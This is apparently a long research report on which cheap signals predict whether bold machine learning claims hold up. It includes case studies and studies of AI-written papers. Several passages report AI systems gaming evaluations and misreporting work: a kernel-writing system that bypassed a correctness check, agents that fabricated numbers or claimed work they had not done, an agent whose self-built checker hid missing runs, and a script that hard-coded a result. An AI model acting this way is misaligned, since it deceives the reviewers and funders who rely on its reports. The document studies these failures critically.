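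Accusations of memorisation can be wrong as well. In the comments on *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a reader objected to a chart in which Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to have memorised a paper. The model came out in October 2025, before the paper came out in December.

A model's memory of how a claim turned out is a problem only when testing it as a forecaster. A funder who asks about a two-year-old claim would be glad if the model remembered that somebody had refuted it. But a model can't remember the outcome of a claim announced last week, so its record on older claims may exaggerate how useful it will be on new ones. Fine-tuned models may also go out of date. The same fine-tuning took GPT-4.1 to 77% but took GPT-3.5, whose training data ended almost three years earlier, to only 54%. GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model, so its age may explain only part of the difference.

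### From a better score to a true claim

Whether these forecasts can help a funder depends largely on what each study counted as the right answer.

| Study | Right answer | Naive comparison | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* | Winner in the paper's own results | 25% | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues | Higher place on a public leaderboard | 25% | 77%, or 49% on newer pairs from other areas |
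| Bansal and colleagues | Direction of the change when someone ran it | about 57% | 82% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Score when an agent ran the experiment | error of 0.56 | error of about 0.41 |
| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' soundness scores | 58% | 71% |
| Baig and colleagues | Experienced researchers' preferences | 50% | 60% |

Both 77% figures measure agreement with reported results. Annotators corrected the first study's test pairs against the original papers and removed some unfair comparisons, but nobody reran the experiments. A model trained on reported results will learn the field's mistakes too. For example, if most papers on new optimisers compare them with a badly tuned AdamW, the model will learn to predict that new optimisers beat AdamW.

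Suppose that 25% of bold claims are sound and that a model, shown the two methods but not the results, picks the method the paper reports as better 77% of the time. If it agrees with sound and unsound claims equally often, its agreement doesn't help predict which will hold up. If it agrees with 90% of the sound claims, it must agree with about 73% of the unsound ones. Its agreement would then raise a claim's chance of holding up from 25% to 29%, and its disagreement would lower the chance to 11%. The 90% is invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

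Bansal and colleagues, and Jaffe and Sherburn, avoid the problem of reported results by running the experiments. But a model can correctly predict a score that was produced by a mistake. In one of the Kaggle competitions, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. A request has a giver only if it succeeded, so the column leaks the answer. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations, close to the 2.96 that Opus had predicted. A paper that reported this gain as progress would be wrong, but a forecaster judged only on scores would have endorsed it.

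Bold claims also differ from most of the experiments in these tests. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 submissions from their benchmark by novelty, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Bansal and colleagues only used changes that could run within 15 minutes. Skill at predicting the effect of a new setting or an extra feature may not extend to predicting the effect of replacing the transformer.

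The missing experiment would compare a model's predictions with the results of fair re-evaluations. Someone could give a model descriptions of the 19 changes to the transformer that Zhao and colleagues tested, without any results, and ask how far each would beat a well-tuned baseline. The model's training data would have to end before that study appeared. The test would need several such studies, because 19 changes, only one or two of which clearly helped, are too few to measure accuracy well.

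A funder can ask a model to predict the result behind a new claim before showing it the paper's results. If the reported margin is several times larger than the forecast, the baseline and the test data are the first things to check.

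## How recent bold claims fared against the signals they carried

Studies of cheap signals mostly cover ordinary papers and small experiments. Funders care more about whether the signals work on bold claims, but nobody seems to have tested them on a large sample of those. The closest substitute is a few well-documented cases, followed from the announcement to the later check.

The eight claims below date from 2024 to 2026. Each drew wide attention, and somebody later published a check of it. Four are about a new architecture or way of training, and four are about something a system had supposedly achieved. The selection deliberately includes both claims that failed and claims that held up, so the share of failures can't be used to estimate how often bold claims fail in general.

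### Three claims that failed or shrank

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced the language model Reflection 70B. He said he had trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B further so that it checked its own reasoning before answering. Shumer called it the world's top open-source model and wrote that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested", as Davison reports in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. Anyone could see a chart of its high scores and download the model. VentureBeat (2024) reported the launch enthusiastically, then added an update four days later saying that outsiders could not reproduce the scores.

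Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had posted its result within two days. According to VentureBeat, the released model scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and well below Llama 3.1 70B, which Shumer said he had started from. Artificial Analysis then got access to a private version, which did better but still fell short of the claims. Because that version ran on someone else's servers, the testers couldn't confirm what they were testing, according to a statement reposted in Enigrand's *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*.

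A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, released the data, the code and a set of corrected scores, which VentureBeat printed beside the originals. He blamed a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an outside service. The score fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 99.2% to 95.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Two of the six scores rose slightly. Critics weren't satisfied, and one pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to match his account.

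Checking the sample size would not have revealed the problem. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so the standard error of a 99.2% score is about a quarter of a percentage point, but by Chaudhary's own account the reported score was 4 percentage points too high. The claim was also broad, covering six benchmarks that tested knowledge, science, maths, programming and following instructions.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard machine learning library. But the abstract of Sakana's report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, also gave a much lower figure, a median speed-up of 1.52 times, with improvements on 186 of 250 tasks.

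Sakana had also released the kernels. A Twitter user examined some of them, and the system turned out to have cheated the evaluation. In its apology, reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company explained that a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory had sometimes let the system avoid the correctness check.

Sakana later published a fuller account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which describes the weaknesses of KernelBench, the set of tasks the company had used. Some tasks compared the new kernel with an inefficient PyTorch program. In others, the correct outputs were so small that a wrong answer could pass as a rounding error, or varied so little between random seeds that a kernel could exploit the pattern. The evaluator METR had judged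 about 40 of the 250 tasks problematic. Kernels that exploited such loopholes achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

Lange and colleagues ran a newer system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the contaminated tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times. Both figures are much closer to the median in the first abstract than to the headline, though they don't directly correct the 2025 claim because they come from a different system.

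Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels was still useful as a comparison. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it on 59 problems, taking for each the fastest kernel that was marked as correct and passed a screen for cheating. KernelBench's developers also repaired the benchmark, and *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes common forms of cheating.

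In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the public website that listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

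Bloom checked the claim quickly because he knew the site. Outsiders also had a clue, because Mark Sellke, the mathematician whose post Weil was sharing, had written only that the problems were "listed as open". Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, dismissed the result as answers scraped off the internet. That seems harsh, since finding ten forgotten solutions is useful work, though it isn't what Weil had claimed.

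### Two claims that mostly held

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and reported strong scores in maths, science and programming, which it credited largely to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published the trained weights, so anyone could test the models, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that the company left out some of the details needed to reproduce them.

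Hugging Face's *Open R1* is a public attempt to fill in those details. The team first re-tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's worked solutions, using four benchmarks. Of the 24 scores, 21 were within 3 points of DeepSeek's. Hugging Face's score was higher in 11 cases and lower in 13, so there is no sign that DeepSeek consistently overstated its models' scores. The largest gap was 7 points (63 against 70), on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek did not say exactly how many answers per problem it averaged, which may account for some of the differences.

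Rebuilding the training is a harder test, and Hugging Face has completed only part of it. Its version of one small model came within about 2 points of DeepSeek's on three benchmarks and scored 4.5 points lower on the fourth. The team trained it on 350,000 worked solutions written by R1, so the result confirms that a small model can learn from R1 but doesn't test how R1 learned. The project's page does not mark the two later stages, which would test the reinforcement learning, as complete. The best support for the recipe comes from other groups, covered in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, that reached comparable performance with similar training and public data.

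Subquadratic's claim that its SubQ model does up to nearly 1,000 times less comparison work on very long texts looked much worse at launch. *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026) offered a private beta and a handful of scores, some of them described as verified by an unnamed third party. The rival models changed from one benchmark to the next. On a test of finding several pieces of information in a long text, the best score, 83, came from a research version. The customer version scored 65.9, below the 74 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Dangel also wrote that SubQ's attention was 52 times faster than an established method while needing "63% less compute". These figures seem inconsistent, and he probably meant 63 times less, since the company gave 64.5 times in June.

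By then Subquadratic had hired Appen, a firm that evaluates other companies' models, to run tests. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reports that SubQ ran 56 times faster than the established method in a raw speed test and scored close to the best models on a difficult coding benchmark.

These tests left much unknown. The speed figure covers a single attention layer at 1 million tokens, and a whole model does other work too. At 12 million tokens, Subquadratic reported only a test of finding one planted fact, which SubQ passed 98% of the time. It reported results on RULER, a broader test with 13 tasks, only at 128,000 tokens, about 1% of that length. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Next Web that the company might have built something real and useful, but that the public evidence did not justify saying it had solved the bottleneck.

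Other researchers have since made the idea more plausible. Millidge's *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) organises summaries of a long text into a tree, which a model searches from the top down instead of comparing every pair of words. The method can be added to an existing model with only brief extra training, and the model kept its performance on reasoning and coding tests. Whittington's *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar method based on clusters.

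Whittington's speed-ups also depended heavily on the baseline. At 10 million tokens, his method read text 72 times faster per layer than full attention in one model, and 23 times faster than the more efficient attention already used in another. For writing text, the gains were 42 times and 5 times. Dangel's headline comparison used a fast version of full attention as the baseline, which makes the speed-up look larger than a comparison with more efficient attention would. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Gervais, 2026) tested an even simpler alternative, in which a model sees only the most recent text and a few fixed tokens. It matched or beat models that researchers had converted to linear attention, a popular design that needs less computation, and did 2 to 10 times better on long-text tasks. Anyone evaluating SubQ would want to see how it compares with this simpler method.

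The model Subquadratic put on public sale in December reads up to 4 million tokens, a third of the length in the launch claim. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a RULER score of 92.6% at that length but none for any rival. The model beats Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 on one of the four tests reported for both. The *SubQ Savant* page lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, so outsiders can now run their own tests cheaply.

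### Right result, wrong explanation

A claimed result can hold up even when the explanation for it fails. The clearest example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), whose puzzle score was largely confirmed but whose two-speed hierarchy turned out to contribute little. The score fell from 41% on 400 public tasks to 32% on 100 hidden ones, but that drop is only about 1.7 standard errors, so luck could explain much of it.

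Researchers test an explanation by ablation, which means removing or replacing one component and leaving everything else alone. HRM combined a hierarchy, a refinement loop, many altered copies of each puzzle and a learned identifier for each puzzle. Comparing the full system with another model can't show which of these parts produced the result, and developers will naturally credit the part they find most original.

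ARC Prize also varied the number of refinement passes, and going from one to eight doubled the score on the public tasks. Refinement mattered mainly during training, since a model trained with it scored over 15 points higher even with only one pass at test time. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation puzzles, with their answers hidden, it still scored 31%. So most of the 41% came from training on the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle. This is allowed, but it isn't the general reasoning ability that HRM's name suggests.

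By the end of the year, the loop had become the accepted explanation for HRM's gains. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops the central theme of that year's progress, and *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that HRM's gains may come largely from repeated passes rather than the hierarchy.

That explanation may also be incomplete. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public tasks, about the same as HRM and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model. He describes an ordinary transformer that predicts each solution piece by piece, apparently with no refinement loop. Like HRM, it trains on the examples from the evaluation puzzles and learns an identifier for each puzzle. Those shared features may matter more than the loop. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar,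 Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) similarly wrote that it was unclear how much of the Tiny Recursive Model's score came from its architecture, from extra computing at test time or from assumptions built in for these tasks.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are a milder case. Liu and colleagues proposed them in 2024 as a promising alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard building block of neural networks. An MLP multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed function. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) explains that a KAN replaces each weight with a small function that the network learns. Liu and colleagues released code and tested KANs mostly on small scientific problems, such as fitting formulas.

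Later, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (2024) showed mathematically that KANs are essentially MLPs with more flexible activation functions (the functions applied to each neuron's summed inputs). A fair baseline for a KAN is therefore an MLP in which each neuron has its own adjustable activation function, and the paper shows how to build one. Most software gives every neuron in a layer the same function, so a standard MLP is a weaker baseline than it needs to be.

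*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a proof that, under mild assumptions, a KAN can be rewritten as an MLP and vice versa, though the size may change a lot. A KAN with L layers of width W, whose learned functions each have G segments, needs on the order of GW²L parameters, while the equivalent MLP in the proof needs on the order of G²W⁴L. The MLP is larger by a factor of about GW², which is 500 for a width of 10 and 5 segments. The proof gives only one way to construct the MLP, and a smaller one might approximate the KAN, but the difference is a reason to expect KANs to be compact on problems that suit them.

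The results are mixed. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found the MLP slightly but consistently more accurate. The best KAN was much smaller and trained much faster, so the study also compared KANs with smaller MLPs, the best of which were still deep, with 11 hidden layers. A KAN may therefore be a reasonable choice when the network has to be small, but these results don't support the expectation that KANs would replace MLPs everywhere.

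### A proof that comes with its own test

Mathematical claims sometimes come with an easily checked signal that is almost as good as a full check. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Barreto then used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify that the argument was logically sound.

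To check a proof formally, somebody translates the theorem and the argument into a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program then checks each step and rejects any gap. The argument's plausibility, style and confident tone don't affect the result. Raising a claim's chance of being right from 25% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 27. A formal proof should far exceed that, because an invalid argument almost never passes.

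The certificate covers only the formal statement as someone wrote it. Erdős sometimes phrased his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, so a proof can be correct but prove the wrong version. A reader has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which is usually much quicker than checking the proof.

A checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. On Christmas morning, less than two weeks before they solved Problem 728, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333 as probably the first that an AI had found by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. A formal certificate would not have prevented this mistake. Nobody could find an earlier proof of Problem 728.

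Such mistakes are common enough to lower the odds that a claimed solution is new. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked "open" on Bloom's site. Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved four and found old solutions to nine more, so only 4 of the 13 apparent solutions (31%) were new.

Other mathematical claims still depend on people to check them. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance in a companion paper, which also gave a simpler version. That is excellent evidence, but few claims will attract so much expert attention. Bloom complains of papers 100 to 200 pages long in which AI both wrote and checked the proof, and which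 no person will ever read. An AI model's opinion of an ordinary written proof is much weaker evidence than a formal check, because the model can overlook a gap.

Formal proofs have limited use for claims about machine learning systems. One could prove how the number of operations in Subquadratic's attention method grows with the length of the text, but people have to measure whether the resulting model answers questions well.

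### The signals side by side

The table lists the signals each claim carried around the time it was announced, as far as the later record shows them. For mathematical claims, the baseline is the existing literature.

| Claim | Test-set size | Artifacts | Breadth | Tuned baseline | Outside evaluation at launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B | Six benchmarks, some with over 1,000 questions | Weights | Wide | Unclear | None that outsiders could confirm | Failed |
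| Sakana's kernels | 250 tasks | Kernels | Many tasks, one input setting each | No, some baselines were slow | None | Shrank from 10–100 times to perhaps 1.5 |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | 10 problems | None | Mathematics only | No, published solutions existed | None | Failed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | From 30 problems per benchmark | Weights, but not the full recipe | Maths, science and programming | Unclear | None | Scores held; others partly rebuilt the recipe |
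| SubQ | Three standard benchmarks | None | Long texts and coding | No, fast version of full attention | Partial, by an unnamed tester | Scores mostly held; the strongest claim is still open |
| HRM | 400 puzzles | Code | Puzzles only | No | None | Score mostly held; explanation failed |
| KANs | Small scientific problems | Code | Narrow | Standard MLPs only | None | Useful in places, not a general replacement |
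| Erdős Problem 728 | One problem | Machine-checked proof | One problem | Yes, people searched for earlier proofs | Other users of Bloom's site | Held |

No column separates the claims that held from the others. If DeepSeek-R1, SubQ and Problem 728 count as having held, two of those three came with artifacts, compared with four of the other five. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so releasing artifacts looks like a slightly bad sign. If Subquadratic had released SubQ's weights, the ratio would have been 1.25, so changing a single case would make releasing artifacts look like a slightly good sign.

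Large test sets and broad evaluation are no better at predicting which claims hold up. Reflection 70B and Sakana's kernels had both, and Problem 728 had neither, although a proof doesn't need them. This fits the general pattern that statistical checks detect noise, since the false claims here came from a bug, a cheating program and a misunderstanding of the word "open".

The baseline column looks more promising. Five claims had a clearly weak or missing comparison. Four of them failed, shrank or kept their result while the proposed explanation did not hold up, and the strongest claim of the fifth, SubQ, remains unproven. That agrees with the re-evaluations of architectures and training recipes, in which a properly tuned baseline usually removed most of the claimed advantage. But HRM is marked "no" partly because ARC Prize later built the missing baseline, and a reader in June 2025 might have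 written "unclear".

Released artifacts did seem to help people learn the truth sooner. Outsiders found the problems with Reflection 70B and Sakana's kernels within days because they could download the files. Subquadratic's critics waited six weeks for a test that the company had commissioned, and almost seven months for a model that anyone could buy access to.

Some claims contained a visible mismatch when they were announced. Sakana's headline claimed a speed-up of up to 100 times, while its abstract gave a median of 1.52. Weil wrote "unsolved" where Sellke had written "listed as open". Anyone can spot these mismatches in a few minutes, but Dangel's two speed figures didn't match either, and SubQ's measured speed-up held. To find out whether a mismatch predicts failure, we would need to test the idea on claims other than those that suggested it.

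Eight cases are too few to settle which signals predict whether a claim will hold up. If a signal had no connection with the truth and appeared in three of the eight claims, it would have a 1 in 56 chance of matching exactly the three that held. But the table has five signals, and slightly different definitions of "wide" or "tuned" would give several more, so there are more chances for a coincidental match.

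Hindsight makes the problem worse, because anyone who fills in the table today knows how each claim turned out and can easily see weak baselines in the ones that failed. Classifying the outcomes also takes judgement. A stricter reader could count SubQ as a partial failure, and a more generous one could count HRM as a success.

Fame also limited which claims could appear here. A bold claim that few people noticed probably never got a published check, whether it was right or wrong. Claims that nobody disputed may also be missing, because disputes help make claims famous. People are also unusually motivated to check famous claims, so they may find flaws in them sooner than in the claims a funder typically sees.

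A better study would record the signals of every bold claim on the day it appeared, using people who could not know the outcome, and check all the claims after a fixed time. If a quarter of the claims held up, and a signal appeared in 70% of those and 30% of the rest, about 60 claims would be enough for a roughly 80% chance of detecting the difference.

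## Whether signals keep working once authors know them

If such a study found a signal that works, funders would start to look for it, and authors would soon find out. Some people expect a signal to stay reliable if it is hard to fake, as a working release or a good score on someone else's private test may be. Others expect authors to supply any feature that funders select for, even if they haven't done the work that used to come with it.

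### Costly signals and Goodhart's law

The hopeful view comes from the economics of job markets. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a qualification can reveal ability, even if it teaches nothing, because able people find it easier to get. Applied to research claims, a signal separates sound from unsound when

cost of the signal for a sound claim < V < cost of the signal for an unsound claim,

where V is what the author gains if readers believe the claim. Suppose that V is a $20,000 grant. Releasing code that regenerates every table might take $1,000 of an author's time if the results are real, and $50,000 if someone has to build a convincing fake. Only authors with real results would then bother, even if everybody knew that funders wanted the code. The signal has to cost the two kinds of author different amounts. A demonstration on thousands of processors costs the same whether or not the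 method is any good, so it mostly shows that the authors have money.

The pessimistic view is Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Selecting on a feature raises the payoff from having it (V), because the feature now brings in money, and better software makes faking easier. Either change can make faking worthwhile. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which signals are much harder to fake than to produce honestly, and how long that will last.

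In an invented example, 25 of 100 bold claims are sound. A feature appears in 60% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Then authors copy the feature into weak papers, which makes it less useful to a funder.

| Unsound claims with the feature | Likelihood ratio | Claims on the funder's shortlist | Share of the shortlist that holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0 | 30 | 50% |
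| 40% | 1.5 | 45 | 33% |
| 55% | 1.1 | 56 | 27% |

The shortlist contains the same 15 sound claims each time, but the funder has to test nearly twice as many claims to find them. By the last row, choosing claims by the feature is hardly better than picking at random.

A ratio near 1 isn't always bad, though. If funders ask for tuned baselines and authors actually tune them, many weak claims will disappear before publication. Tuned baselines would no longer distinguish one claim from another, but a larger share of published claims would hold up.

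The clearest measurement of a signal losing its value comes from labour economics. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where people compete for coding jobs by sending a price and a short written proposal. Before large language models spread, tailoring a proposal to the job by one standard deviation more raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring was a useful signal because it took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. After the models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish.

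Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reviewers have more information than a proposal and a price, so losing written signals could do less harm in research.

### Prose and checklists

Good writing has lost some of its value as a signal in research too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024. They used word patterns to identify abstracts that a model had probably helped to write, and measured complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers written without a model's help, but a worse chance for papers written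 with it. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

This evidence measures the complexity of writing and whether papers were published, which are not the same as clarity and whether claims hold up. The method also misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. But a reversed signal is worse for the reader than one with a likelihood ratio of 1, which is only uninformative. The reversal may mean that authors with weak results rely on a model most. Raff found it easier to reproduce papers that he understood on one reading, but those papers were published before these tools existed, so his finding may no longer apply. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on the reputation of authors and their institutions.

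Checklists are also easy to fake. The NeurIPS checklist has 15 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or "not applicable" and a short justification. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) describes an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that authors could use to compare these answers with their paper. Most authors who answered a survey afterwards found it useful. But when the researchers had a model add invented details to the justifications, the assistant became significantly more lenient. A newer model that also read the code might be harder to fool.

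### Papers written by AI

AI systems that write whole papers are an extreme test of signals that are easy to check, because they can produce tables, error bars and citations without running the experiments. People writing weak papers can use the same tools.

Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, gave six such systems the hypotheses and experimental designs of eight papers that had won awards at ICML 2025. The systems produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and a panel of three AI reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37. Three people then reviewed each accepted paper, knowing that an AI had written it. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews, so at least six of the ten papers received such a complaint.

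CycleResearcher, which writes papers without running experiments, drew the fewest complaints, in 33% of reviews. At most three of its papers reached this stage, so the ranking could be luck. Still, even experienced reviewers who expected fabrication couldn't reliably recognise it from the text. The systems used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and current models probably do better work and write more convincingly.

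Released code makes fabrication easier to catch, but only if somebody examines it. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues collected 144 AI-generated papers, all with code, and extracted 6,978 claims, mostly single numbers. A coding agent looked for the source of each number in the code and ran the experiment if reading wasn't enough. It verified 50% of the claims, could not settle 29%, and classed 21% as fabricated. That label covers any contradiction between a paper and its code, data or output, including honest bugs.

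On 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications the agent reported. Nobody measured how many it missed, but a second version, built on OpenAI's Codex, found 270 in the same papers that the experts confirmed, though it also raised more false alarms. Unless the two versions divided the results into claims differently, the first missed at least 128, and the 21% figure is too low.

Of the 144 papers, 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as the main authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) estimates that only 44% of all submissions had no invented references. Chen and colleagues found fabrications in 16 of 27 accepted papers and 22 of 27 rejected ones, so acceptance looks like a mildly good sign, although the gap could be chance. The agent also couldn't check 69% of the claims in accepted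 papers, compared with 17% in rejected ones, so some fabrications in the accepted papers may have gone unnoticed. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 14% of the fabricated claims, usually because the paper contradicted itself.

One of these submissions reported a success rate of 85.5%, with a margin of 4.5 points. Its evaluation script set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise, so running it would have produced roughly the published number, with plausible error bars. Code that produces the tables is therefore weak evidence until someone checks that it computes them from real data.

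### A check that the authors knew about

The AI systems in these studies may not have known what the checkers would look for. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents instructions that set out the conditions a paper had to meet, including that every number must trace back to a log. The group, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked scientists connected with US national laboratories to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit and up to five chances to continue.

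Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work that it had not done. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion. If the pass mark had been 90% of the criteria, which would allow one or two failures, 104 papers would still have failed.

Carelessness explains many of the failures. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its launch script, then built a completion checker from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues inspected the working records of 64 papers and found overly lenient self-checking of this kind in 58.

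In a re-analysis, *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, which suggests that invention explains only a minority of unsupported numbers. An automatic test that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have passed 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

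The count of 114 also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring agent and so graded its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, twice as many passed.

Six of the nine agents failed the check on every paper even though they knew what it covered, so announcing a demanding check does not make it easy to pass. But GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, and if most agents reach that level, a pass will be weak evidence about any one paper. FARS, the newest system that Chen and colleagues examined, had already reached this point on their test, with 98% of its claims verified. Some of the improvement is probably real, since an agent that keeps accurate numbers has done better work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found at least one agent, though, whose headline numbers satisfied the judge even when the researchers'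 software could not trace most of its numbers. That software is cautious, however, and people could trace most of the numbers it failed to certify.

### Counting errors

A reader can now also have a model count a paper's mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes the GPT-5 checker that flagged an error in 99.2% of papers. One model lists objective errors, such as wrong formulas or a table that contradicts the text, and another removes false alarms. Across 2,500 randomly chosen papers, the average count rose at all three venues, including from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS. The count also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so the long appendices that are more common in later NeurIPS files don't fully explain the increase.

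In the researchers' tests, the checker was wrong about one flag in six and missed four in ten real errors. If those rates hold generally, 5.9 flags per paper correspond to about 4.9 real errors, out of roughly 8 in the paper. The 55% rise is reliable only if the checker is equally accurate on old and new papers, which nobody tested. The study doesn't establish why errors increased.

An error count might be a useful signal today, though nobody seems to have tested whether papers with fewer errors hold up more often. Authors could easily game it by correcting errors before they submit, since a check costs less than $0.50 and about three-quarters of the checker's proposed corrections were right. Those corrections would improve the paper without making its main claim more likely to hold up. The researchers told both models to ignore experimental design, so a badly tuned baseline doesn't count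 as an error.

### Which signals are hardest to fake

The table ranks six signals from easiest to hardest to fake. The ranking rests on reasoning about what faking each signal would require, because nobody seems to have measured a signal's likelihood ratio for machine learning claims before and after authors learned of it.

| Signal | What faking it takes now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prose | Seconds with a language model | Direct for complex prose: its link with publication reversed in AI-assisted papers |
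| Checklists | Minutes, to invent justifications | Direct, from one test of one AI assistant |
| Code that exists | An AI agent's working session | Strong for AI-written papers: the agent verified only half the claims in papers with code |
| Authors who answer | Seconds for a fluent reply, far more for a new experiment | None on faking |
| Code that produces the tables | Running the experiments, or disguising invented numbers | Partial: most agents failed a related check that they knew about |
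| Outside evaluation | Influencing a test that someone else runs | A few cases only |

The best-supported finding is that a paper can have code that doesn't produce its tables. This probably applies to human authors too, since few of the NeurIPS releases that AuditOwl inspected were complete.

Whether a reply from authors is still a useful signal depends on the question. When Raff wrote to authors, replying took some thought, but a language model can now draft a plausible reply immediately. A request to run the method with a setting the reader chooses is much harder to satisfy without a working method.

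Outside evaluation ranks highest because authors don't control the questions, but they may control other things, such as the server that runs the model, as happened with Reflection 70B. They can also try repeatedly. If a weak system has a 5% chance of passing a private test by luck, ten independent attempts give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once, and the authors can leave out the failures. An evaluator who publishes every attempt removes this advantage. Authors may also try to manipulate an AI evaluator through the paper it reads, as the organisers of Agents4Science found in two submissions.

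Honest error may be a bigger problem with bold claims than fakery. Authors who compared their method with a badly tuned baseline usually believe their result. Their code runs and produces the tables, and they can answer questions honestly. They can give these signals as easily as authors whose results are sound, so the signals can't separate the two groups even if nobody games them. An outside evaluation can, if the evaluator tunes the baseline and also runs the new method.

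## When to trust a signal and when to pay for a test

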